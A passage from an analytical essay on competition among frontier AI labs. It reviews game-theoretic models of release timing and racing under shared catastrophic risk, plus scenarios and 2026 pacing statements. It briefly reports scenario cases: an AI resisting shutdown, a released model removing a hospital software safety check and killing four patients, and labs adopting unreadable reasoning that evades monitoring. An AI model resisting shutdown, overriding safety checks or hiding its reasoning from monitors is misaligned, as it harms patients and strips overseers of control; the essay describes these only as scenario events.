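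*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines the same two forces in a more detailed model of two countries. Research productivity grows tenfold as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists, and the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's knowledge. Gan derives these rates, rather than measuring them, by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and must rely more on its own slower research.

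Labs can lower c by hiding their results. They can stop publishing, conceal how their models reason or delay a release. OpenAI hid the method behind o1, but releasing the model still revealed that the method worked. Keeping the model inside the company would have hidden both, at least until an employee talked or left. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately and all labs work from one shared frontier.

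The two rates may therefore move in opposite directions. As AI does more of the research, k rises and a lead becomes more valuable, so the leading lab has a stronger reason to keep its results secret, which lowers c. Evidence that rivals caught up quickly between 2024 and 2026 would be a less reliable guide to a period when leaders had stronger reasons for secrecy.

### A scenario with three close competitors

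Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) explores what a closer race might look like. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and uses the same timeline and some of the same invented companies as AI 2027. OpenBrain enters 2027 only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Veld also assumed that OpenBrain's misaligned AI would resist being shut down, so competition doesn't account for every difference from AI 2027.

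Competition has its clearest effect on releases. In May and June 2027, some executives want more time to fix their models and would rather use their chips for research. Others argue that the first to launch will attract the revenue and investment needed for the next data centers. The second group wins, and the companies start selling agents that can automate much of software engineering. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases nothing during these months.

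NeuroMorph releases its model early, and a hospital network uses it to update medication software. The model removes a safety check, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and more than doubles the share of its computing power it uses for safety. Veld thinks that labs in a close race are tempted to neglect safety, but also that early releases probably reduce some risks, because the public and the government see sooner what AI can do.

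The race doesn't stay close. OpenBrain adopts a more efficient form of reasoning that people can't read, and NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris holds back because it couldn't monitor such a model properly, and it loses ground despite having more computing power. By the summer OpenBrain is pulling away from both rivals, and in October the rivals merge to compete. The President later orders the sale of most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. In the small model's terms, k overtakes c during 2027. Veld's scenario therefore supports the multi-lab view only for the period before AI takes over most of the research.

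### What the view predicts about releases

If rivals will soon match an improvement, a lab has good reason to sell it while it is still an advantage. The multi-lab view therefore predicts frequent releases, each a small improvement on the last. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second, and to 51 for OpenAI and Anthropic in the third. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November 18, 2026, and 44 so far that year.

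Such counts overstate the number of advances at the frontier. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, points out that many releases are cheaper or more specialized versions of an existing flagship. Anthropic released a model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, but the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either Anthropic or OpenAI. A fair test of the prediction would count only models that raise a lab's best score.

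The view also predicts that labs will launch soon after their rivals. A lab that falls behind in the rankings risks losing customers each week it stays behind, so it should quickly release any model that is nearly ready. Windows Central reported in January 2025 that, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will pull up some releases." A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*.

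A lab can't finish a model in an hour, though it may be able to release one that is ready. Launches can also fall close together by chance because labs release so often. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* described a cheaper OpenAI model as an answer to Gemini 4 Carbon, but OpenAI had released it on October 26, two days before Google announced Carbon. A launch can count as a response only if it comes after the rival's news, and the case is stronger if it also comes earlier than the lab had planned.

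If several labs stay close, each should lead only briefly. Suppose three labs each release a new flagship every five months, evenly spaced, and each new model beats all earlier ones. The lead would then change hands about every seven weeks, which is also the median stay at the top since early 2024. Carbon's stay was shorter. Google announced on October 28 that Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, and about two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it, PYMNTS reported. Carbon's general release came a day after Fable's, so most developers may never have been able to buy Carbon while it was in first place.

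A single leader could also launch in response to its rivals, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, so the two views differ more in what they predict labs will hold back. In a close race, a lab that holds back its best model for long risks losing customers to a rival with an equally good one, so public models should stay nearly as good as the best ones labs use internally.

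## Formal models of when a lab releases

The single-leader and multi-lab views both depend on when a lab gains more by releasing a model than by waiting. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for companies deciding when to adopt a new technology. Two papers from 2026 apply the same methods to AI labs. In these papers, a lab chooses only its release date. Separate formal models cover how fast labs develop AI when they share a risk.

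### A lab with no rival

Suppose a lab is still improving a model and could release it at any time. Waiting gives customers a better product but delays the revenue. The **discount rate**, r, measures how much the lab minds the delay. If r is 0.1, a dollar that arrives one unit of time from now is worth about 90 cents today.

A lone lab should keep working as long as the model's value is growing faster than the discount rate, and release when the growth slows to that rate. For example, if the discount rate is 1% a month, the lab should wait while another month of work would make the model 3% more valuable, and release once another month would add only 1%.

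Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, starts from this rule and illustrates it with a simple formula for a model's quality, q, after development time t:

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

Quality starts at 0 and approaches a maximum of 1 at a speed set by γ. The model's value equals its quality. With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, quality at t = 1 is 0.63 and growing at a rate of 58%, so the lab waits. At t = 2, quality is 0.86 and the growth rate is 16%. At t = 2.40, quality is 0.91 and the growth rate has fallen to 10%, equal to r, so the lab releases. In general, the release date is ln((γ + r)/r)/γ. A lab that needed money sooner, with r = 0.2, would release at t = 1.79.

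This rule does not depend on competitors. It formalizes the single-leader prediction that a leader chooses its release dates for its own reasons, but it omits one of those reasons, the value of keeping a model back for the lab's own research.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose there are two identical labs. The first to release gets a share α of the market, where α is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. Qi attributes this first-mover advantage to reputation, switching costs, and developers who build on whichever product comes first.

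Once its rival has released, the second lab can no longer be first, so it follows the lone-lab rule and releases at 2.40. A model released then is worth 0.715 after discounting. If α is 0.60, the second lab gets 40% of that, or 0.286.

The lab that goes first gets 60% of the value of whatever it has ready. Right at the start, that is close to nothing, and going second is better. Just before 2.40 it is 0.429, so both labs would like to go first at about that time. But if one lab plans to release at 2.40, the other gains by releasing slightly earlier. The first lab would then do better to release earlier still, and so on. The undercutting stops at the **preemption time**, when going first is worth no more than going second:

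α × e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)) = (1 − α) × 0.715

For α = 0.60, the solution is t = 0.72. The reasoning comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which showed that with two firms the threat of preemption makes both roles equally profitable. The table gives the results for Qi's example with four values of α, and the last column shows what each lab would get if both released at the preemption time.

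| First-mover share α | First release | Quality at first release | Second release | Payoff to each lab | Payoff to each if both release at the first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 2.40 | 0.322 | 0.293 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 0.286 | 0.238 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 2.40 | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.40 | 0.143 | 0.089 |

In this model, if the first lab to release gets even a slightly larger share of the market, 55% instead of half, the first release comes in less than half the time a lone lab would take.

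### Do rivals release together?

Qi wrongly claims that both labs release at the preemption time, and predicts from this that launches will cluster. If both labs released at 0.72 with α = 0.60, they would split the market and get 0.238 each. Either could instead get 0.286 by waiting until 2.40, or almost the same by releasing a moment before the other.

The paper's own Lemma 1 uses the second of these arguments to prove that the labs can't both release at the same date before 2.40, but Proposition 2 then has them do so. An appendix mentions that random choices would handle the simultaneous case, but doesn't work out how. Different numbers wouldn't fix Proposition 2, because a joint release at the preemption time is always worth 1/(2α) times as much as waiting, and that ratio is less than 1 whenever there is any first-mover advantage.

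The standard result is a staggered release. One firm moves at the preemption time, the other waits for its own best date, and each is equally likely to be first (Hoppe 2002, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*). *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg 2016) shows how this can happen without any agreement about who goes first. Steg divides time into short steps and lets each firm move with some probability at each step. As the steps get shorter, the outcome approaches one in which a single firm moves at the preemption time.

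In Qi's example with α = 0.60, the second launch should therefore come 1.68 units after the first, more than twice as long as the first model took to develop. The gap is 1.35 units if α is 0.55 and 2.20 if it is 0.80. A stronger incentive to preempt lengthens the gap, so in this model a cluster of launches suggests that the incentive is weak.

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, two firms can adopt a technology at the same time, but only late in the game and only if preemption gains them little. The first firm to adopt earns extra profit only until the other adopts too. Late enough in the game, a rival would respond at once, so going first would gain nothing and both firms can wait for a joint date. This can't happen in Qi's model, because a lab that releases one day early keeps the larger share forever. Axios's account of IT teams that avoid long commitments suggests that a short-lived advantage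 is more realistic.

With three or more labs, preemption can produce a cluster of releases. Suppose labs compete so intensely to be second that the second release will come early. To have the market to itself for a while, a lab would have to release even earlier, with an even weaker model. If having one competitor is almost as profitable as having none, this isn't worth it, and two labs release together. A cluster of launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore result from strong preemption, weak preemption or chance, and the launch dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

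### Other testable predictions

Qi makes seven predictions and cites a run of four launches in November 2025 as confirmation of the one about clustering. Another is that the time between releases should shrink as more labs reach the frontier. A third is that when there are fewer labs, each should develop its models for longer and release them at higher quality. Qi calls this a concentration paradox because it puts competition policy in conflict with safety.

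The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that the first lab's share stays the same however many labs there are, while the others divide the rest. With α = 0.60, adding a third lab moves the preemption time from 0.72 to 0.28, but it also raises the ratio of the first lab's share to each other lab's share from 1.5 to 3. If that ratio had stayed at 1.5, the third lab would not have changed the preemption time.

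The formal model also predicts, at least for the first release, that labs will release earlier in markets where customers find it harder to switch, such as business software built on a lab's AI model, than in consumer chatbots. This could be hard to test, since a lab often launches the same AI model in both markets on the same day.

Qi also expects a lab with a large jump in capability to delay its release longer, and a lab with a marginal improvement to release sooner, before the gap closes. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equations, in which a better model wins no extra market share.

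Promises to wait should be more common among labs with plenty of money and patience, and should break down when the first-mover advantage is large. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures lagged behind, and Qi treats this as direct confirmation. The decision fits the prediction, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as the reason. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show whether a smaller first-mover advantage would have saved the commitment.

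The last prediction is that labs will announce earlier and release worse models if rules make them wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it.

### Would a mandatory delay backfire?

Qi presents the harm from mandatory delays as the paper's most striking result. The result depends on a quality freeze, which means a lab can't improve its model after announcing it. Drug companies face a similar rule: they can't change a drug's formula while the regulator reviews it. Qi argues that labs would move their announcements earlier by the whole waiting period. With α = 0.60 and a required wait of 0.5, they would announce at 0.22 and still release at 0.72, but the model's quality would be 0.20 instead of 0.51.

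The result doesn't follow, even with the freeze. The wait delays revenue equally for the lab that goes first and the lab that goes second, so it cuts both payoffs by 5%. The payoffs are still equal when the announcement comes at 0.72, so the first lab would announce then and release at 1.22, with a quality of 0.51. Customers would get an older model than the lab could have built by 1.22, but it would be no worse than the one they would have got without the rule. The paper's appendix derives the same condition but then subtracts the waiting period from the answer.

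Qi accepts that a delay wouldn't backfire without the freeze, and expects it to postpone the release and improve the AI model. That expectation is also doubtful. If labs can keep working during the wait, only the release date matters to them, so they could announce an unfinished AI model at 0.22 and release it at 0.72 with the usual quality of 0.51. The delay would have no effect unless it lasted longer than 0.72. Labs would therefore announce early only when that is harmless, and the formal model gives no reason to expect a waiting period to make released AI models worse.

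The paper's case for a minimum quality standard is stronger, because a standard directly forbids the early release. With α = 0.70 and the paper's baseline weight on harm, the best release date for society is 2.64. A lone lab would release at 2.40, and competition brings the first release forward to 0.38. Preemption, rather than a lone lab's neglect of safety, therefore causes nearly all of the problem in this example. But since only one of the two labs would release at 0.38, the total loss is about half of what Qi reports.

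All of these policy results also assume that a better model is safer and that a perfect model does no harm. That assumption suits a product whose main danger is that it malfunctions, but it suits frontier AI less well because a more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

### When a lab would rather go second

In Qi's model, everyone knows in advance how good and how dangerous an AI model will be. Choi and colleagues study two labs that don't know whether their models are safe. A lab that releases in the first of two periods finds out. If its model is safe, the lab keeps selling it in the second period. If not, there is an accident, and the lab pays damages and withdraws the model.

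A lab that waits can run a beta test, which catches some unsafe models and never flags a safe one. It can also see whether its rival has an accident. Because labs use similar methods, an accident at one makes an accident at the other more likely. Labs that release at the same time split the market equally. If one releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps a share α of the market, again more than half, after the other releases.

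The table applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to three invented cases. In each, the models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe. A lab alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe model and pays 1 in damages for an unsafe one. Each entry is a lab's expected profit over both periods.

| | α = 0.8, test catches 84% | α = 0.8, test catches 100% | α = 0.6, test catches 77% |
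|---|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both wait | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Release while the rival waits | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wait while the rival releases | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Equilibrium | Both release now | Both release now, or both wait | Both wait |

In the first case, a lab earns more by releasing now whatever its rival does. Both release and get 0.10, although they would have got 0.11 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

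With a perfect test, waiting is worth much more, and there are two equilibria. If each lab expects the other to wait, both wait and each gets 0.20. If each expects the other to release, both release and each gets 0.10, because a lab that waited while its rival released would get only 0.08. Choi and colleagues attribute this second equilibrium to the fear of missing out. The labs' technology and costs are the same in both equilibria, so a rumor that a rival was about to launch might be enough to start the race.

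In the third case, the first-mover advantage is smaller and the test misses more. Both labs would gain if both released now and learned whether their models were safe. But each would rather let the other find out first, since waiting while the rival releases is worth 0.16. So neither releases, and each gets 0.08. With other numbers, one lab releases and the other waits.

Choi and colleagues then vary the risk and the first-mover advantage together and find three regimes. They keep damages equal to one period's profit and consider only risks above 50%, because below that an immediate release is profitable on average and the labs have no shared reason to wait. If α is 0.75, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance that a model is unsafe is between 50% and about 60%. Between about 60% and 73%, too few labs release early. Above that, neither lab releases early, whether or not they cooperate.

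The boundary between racing and waiting rises with the first-mover advantage but never exceeds two-thirds. Within a regime, the problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. More closely correlated risks make a race more likely, because if one lab's model is safe, its rival's probably is too. An early lead in market share is then worth more, since a competitor is sure to arrive.

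These percentages aren't estimates for real models. If damages were nine times a period's profit, an immediate release would stop being profitable on average at a risk of 10% instead of 50%. The useful result is the order in which labs' behavior changes as the danger grows: they first release too early, then wait for each other, and then wait because the danger justifies it.

Hoppe found a similar switch in a model where the first firm to adopt a technology reveals whether it works. A slightly lower chance of success can turn a race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off, because they no longer waste profits competing to be first.

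Waiting for a rival makes sense only if the rival's launch quickly reveals something that a lab's own tests would miss. A flaw in a chatbot might show up within days, but a danger from misuse might take many months to appear, and by then the waiting lab would have lost its customers. Choi and colleagues also assume that a lab can withdraw an unsafe model and prevent further harm, which is impossible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

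Choi and colleagues suggest setting damages high enough that the labs would jointly prefer to wait whenever waiting is best for society. That wouldn't stop the labs from racing each other, so they also favor reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models. Qi is less sure that this would help. In one version of Qi's model, a trailing lab gives its model away to weaken the leader's hold on the market, and the leader releases earlier to make money before that happens.

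### What the models leave out

Quality doesn't affect market share in either of the 2026 models. In Qi's example with α = 0.60, the first lab's model has a quality of 0.51 and the second lab's has 0.91, but the first lab keeps 60% of the market. This is implausible for frontier AI, where the leading lab changes so often.

In *Better Late than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) let profits depend on the difference in quality between two firms' products. Under some conditions, the model produces the usual race. Under others, one firm enters early with a weaker product, on the date it would have chosen without the threat of preemption, while the other keeps improving its product and earns more in the end. In their example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they value quality, because the two products then appeal to different people. The AI market may be like this,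 with some customers paying for the best model and many others content with a cheap one.

Going first may not be an advantage. Hoppe describes research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which later entrants did better on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. Hoppe also reports a model in which firms race to be first if improving a product takes mainly time, but if it takes mainly money, being second can be more profitable and the first release comes later. This reason for waiting may not apply to frontier labs, because although they spend enormous sums on research, they keep spending after each release, while the firms in the model stop.

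The models also offer little guidance on unequal labs. Choi and colleagues assume the labs are identical. Qi includes a version in which one lab develops faster and releases first, and the slower lab follows later. But the equation for the faster lab's release date compares its own payoff from going first with the slower lab's payoff from going second, a choice neither lab faces. As a result, the leader hurries more when its rival is slower.

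The faster lab only has to release just before the slower one would be willing to go first. With α = 0.60, that date is 1.14 instead of 0.72 if the rival develops half as fast, and 2.37 if it develops a tenth as fast, which is almost the date a lone lab would choose. The preemption model therefore approaches the lone-lab rule as the faster lab's lead grows. A lab with a small lead still has to watch its rival, but a very large lead lets it nearly ignore the rival, as the single-leader model predicts.

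A lab has to know how far along its rival is to use this rule, but labs hide their internal models from each other. Hoppe cites work by Hendricks in which doubts about a rival's ability to innovate tend to delay the first move. Secrecy might therefore delay releases, at least while each lab thinks the other may not be ready.

A formal model with a single release date also can't represent limited access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models one lab that chooses between releasing a model to everyone and giving it first to defenders, the people who protect computer systems, while attackers have only the previous generation. How the two choices compare depends on how much more capable the new model is than the old one, not on its absolute capability. The formal model doesn't include a second lab that might release publicly in the meantime. Qi briefly considers such a rival and expects a larger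 first-mover advantage to shorten the period of limited access, because the lab then loses more customers for each week it delays public release.

Finally, labs release models repeatedly, but the 2026 papers give each lab only one to release. Repeated releases let labs punish a rival that breaks a promise to wait, which Qi considers necessary for such promises to work. They also make it matter who advances next. Hoppe describes a model by Riordan and Salant in which two firms can upgrade their technology repeatedly. If the firms compete on price, the same firm makes every upgrade and its dominance grows. If each instead chooses how much to produce, they can take turns upgrading. Neither version clearly fits AI labs, which undercut each other's prices but are also limited in how much they can sell by a shortage of chips.

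## Formal models of how fast labs develop when the danger is shared

In models of release timing, a lab picks a release date for something it is already building. Labs also decide how fast to build and how much care to take, and these decisions affect their rivals too if a disaster at one lab could be large enough to ruin them all. In most formal models of this problem, competing labs build faster than they would if they chose their pace jointly. The models differ on whether labs can slow down voluntarily and on whether it helps for labs to know each other's progress.

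### Cutting corners to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

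A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill counts for more than risk-taking.

Suppose e = 1, every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second. If the best team took full precautions, the second could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. To be sure of winning, the best team has to cut its own safety to 0.3, because the second team would then need a safety level below zero to beat it. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a big enough lead can take every precaution and still win.

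Teams are more careful when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose two teams with μ = 4 and e = 1 are both taking full precautions. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by only 0.0025, because the two capabilities are probably not close enough for the cut to change who wins. Because the team already wins half the time, the cut also adds 0.005 to its chance of causing a disaster, so it isn't worth making. If the teams can see that they are nearly level, a small cut is enough to win, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

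The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with e = 1.

| Importance of skill, μ | Teams | Disaster risk if no one knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

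More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Knowledge isn't always harmful, since it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves when enmity is low and skill matters little.

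Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and, where enmity is high, keeping capabilities secret. They acknowledged that secrecy can undermine trust. The case for secrecy also depends on each team making a single choice. Teams in this model can't see a rival cutting corners and respond, but most agreements between competitors rely on members being able to do so.

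### Two labs and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that continuously observe and respond to each other. Each lab chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the highest level of capability the world can handle safely, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of whichever lab is ahead. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the **hazard**, and permanently ends both labs' profits.

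A lab's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. The labs can both race or both pace, where pacing means moving along the threshold at speed ½.

If both labs race, each lab's capability grows faster by ½. Its own progress adds 1 to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts ½, for a net gain of ½. When the hazard is below ½, both labs find racing worth the danger, and there is no equilibrium in which they keep pacing.

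A lab slightly ahead of a rival that always races gives up a full 1 in growth by slowing to the threshold's speed, since its rival's progress is the same either way. It gains by slowing only if the hazard is above 1. When the hazard is between ½ and 1, racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria. Both labs would prefer that both pace, but neither wants to pace alone. In a numerical example from this range, a leader that slows temporarily against a rival that always races gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had kept racing. When the hazard is above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing from every position no longer is.

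In general the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises as the frontier gets further above safety, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, and more patient labs are also more likely to pace. But even very fast safety progress doesn't remove the racing equilibrium.

In the pacing equilibrium, a lab that is behind always races. The leader may race for a while too, but it stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the labs are level and back at the threshold, both move along it. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. If safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile, the leader keeps racing. A follower that speeds up while the leader pauses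 is therefore not necessarily breaking an agreement.

The analysis so far assumes that each lab can see the other's progress. In practice, outsiders learn about labs' internal models late or never, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a lab deploys each model a fixed time after developing it. Only then does the model become visible, earn money and create danger. A lab that breaks an agreement can therefore race undetected until that time has passed, and it can permanently keep the lead it gains before its rival finds out and starts racing too.

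The table uses the example above with a discount rate of 3 and, for simplicity, a constant hazard above the threshold. The lags are calculated from the paper's formulas, and one unit of time is how long a racing lab takes to raise its capability by 1.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria when labs see each other's progress at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
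| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Any |

Even at the highest hazard, a lag brings back an equilibrium in which both labs race if they start level. When the labs are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other still sets the frontier.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR. This is nearly the opposite of the advice in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that earlier model, information is dangerous because a lab can use it only to work out how many corners it must cut to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab can use it to catch a rival that has broken an agreement. Frontier labs deal with each other repeatedly, so the later model seems closer to their situation. But it has only two labs,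 and safety progresses at the same speed whatever they do. If a pause also freed people and chips for safety research, slowing down would be more beneficial than it is in the model.

### How much of the speed comes from the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan quantifies the difference between racing and slowing down together. Like Gan's two-country model, this one covers progress from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each of three labs chooses a share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share constant throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

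In one model, the shared danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. One lab wins a large commercial prize at the end, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

When three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months. A common rule that sets the same share for all three to maximize their combined value would cut that share to 0.06% and lengthen development to 69 months. The labs can still finish with so small a share only because their computing power doubles every six months.

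The gap arises because the labs compete for the prize and because each lab ignores part of the danger it creates. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, but the lab that caused it counts only its own loss.

Gan measures these forces by how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, the month has to lower the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by only 0.0025 to make up for the later profits. A racing lab counts only a third of the loss, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.0075. It would also lose ground in the race, which raises the required reduction by another 0.075. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

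| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger from its own research, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab still ignores its rivals' losses | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

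Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the labs first count all the danger from their own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two effects multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on the order and neither figure is the true one. Gan reports the average of the two, 65%.

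These results are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The 18 months for racing is therefore an assumption, and the model contributes the 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%.

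The fitting fails in some plausible cases. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. The fitting also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those aren't estimates for a full-speed race.

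The labs can still move fast when these failures occur. With a short period and the contest at its original strength, they race at the maximum of 95%. When catastrophe is unlikely, they would spend more than half of their computing power on research even without a contest, so a prize is no longer necessary to explain why they hurry.

The model's omission of customer revenue is probably a bigger weakness. Labs in the model earn nothing from the computing power they devote to customers, so a lab that slows down loses only time and some of its chance at the prize. In practice, frontier labs pay for their chips partly from sales, and better AI systems increase those sales.

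### More labs, and one lab that holds back

In Gan's model, each extra lab makes the others race harder, because each lab bears a smaller part of the total loss and has one more rival to beat. Labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. These results assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the others may slow down when it arrives, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, for up to five labs.

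Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so development is faster and more dangerous.

They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

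The effect of limiting computing power depends on the same cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms, it also makes the outcome safer because they can do more safety work. A cap on chips could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry and improve it in a crowded one. With three to five companies near the frontier, it isn't obvious which kind of industry AI is, and we can't determine that from the cutoff in an abstract model.

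The two models differ on what one lab can achieve by holding back. UChicago Harris describes a case in which a firm convincingly commits to going slower and its competitors slow down in response. In Gan's calculations, if one of three labs adopts the common rule's tiny research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. When the prize is large compared with the labs' other value, rivals slow down a little as one lab slows, but when it is small, they can speed up.

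Openness can have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each lab's research would also advance every lab equally, so each lab would face the same trade-off between added danger and time saved as the whole industry. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the common rule's pace without any agreement.

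The catch-up rate is so high relative to the compounding rate that no gap can open. Real releases are very different from this because they come late, labs keep much of their research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### The 2026 calls for pacing

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same problem as these models. It says that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow the whole frontier don't exist yet. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

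On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival labs backed him within days. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right," and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed toward the right path.

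The models differ on whether such statements can change anything. In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once and can't punish each other, so every lab would gain by breaking a pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, and labs race only because they expect each other to. A public promise could change that expectation if labs could check that others were keeping it.

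Some of the September proposals would help with the checking. Musk also suggested that labs give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks, which would let rivals learn sooner what a lab has. Embedded evaluators could also shorten this delay, but only if they told rivals or a regulator how capable the internal models were. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* noted that labs had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

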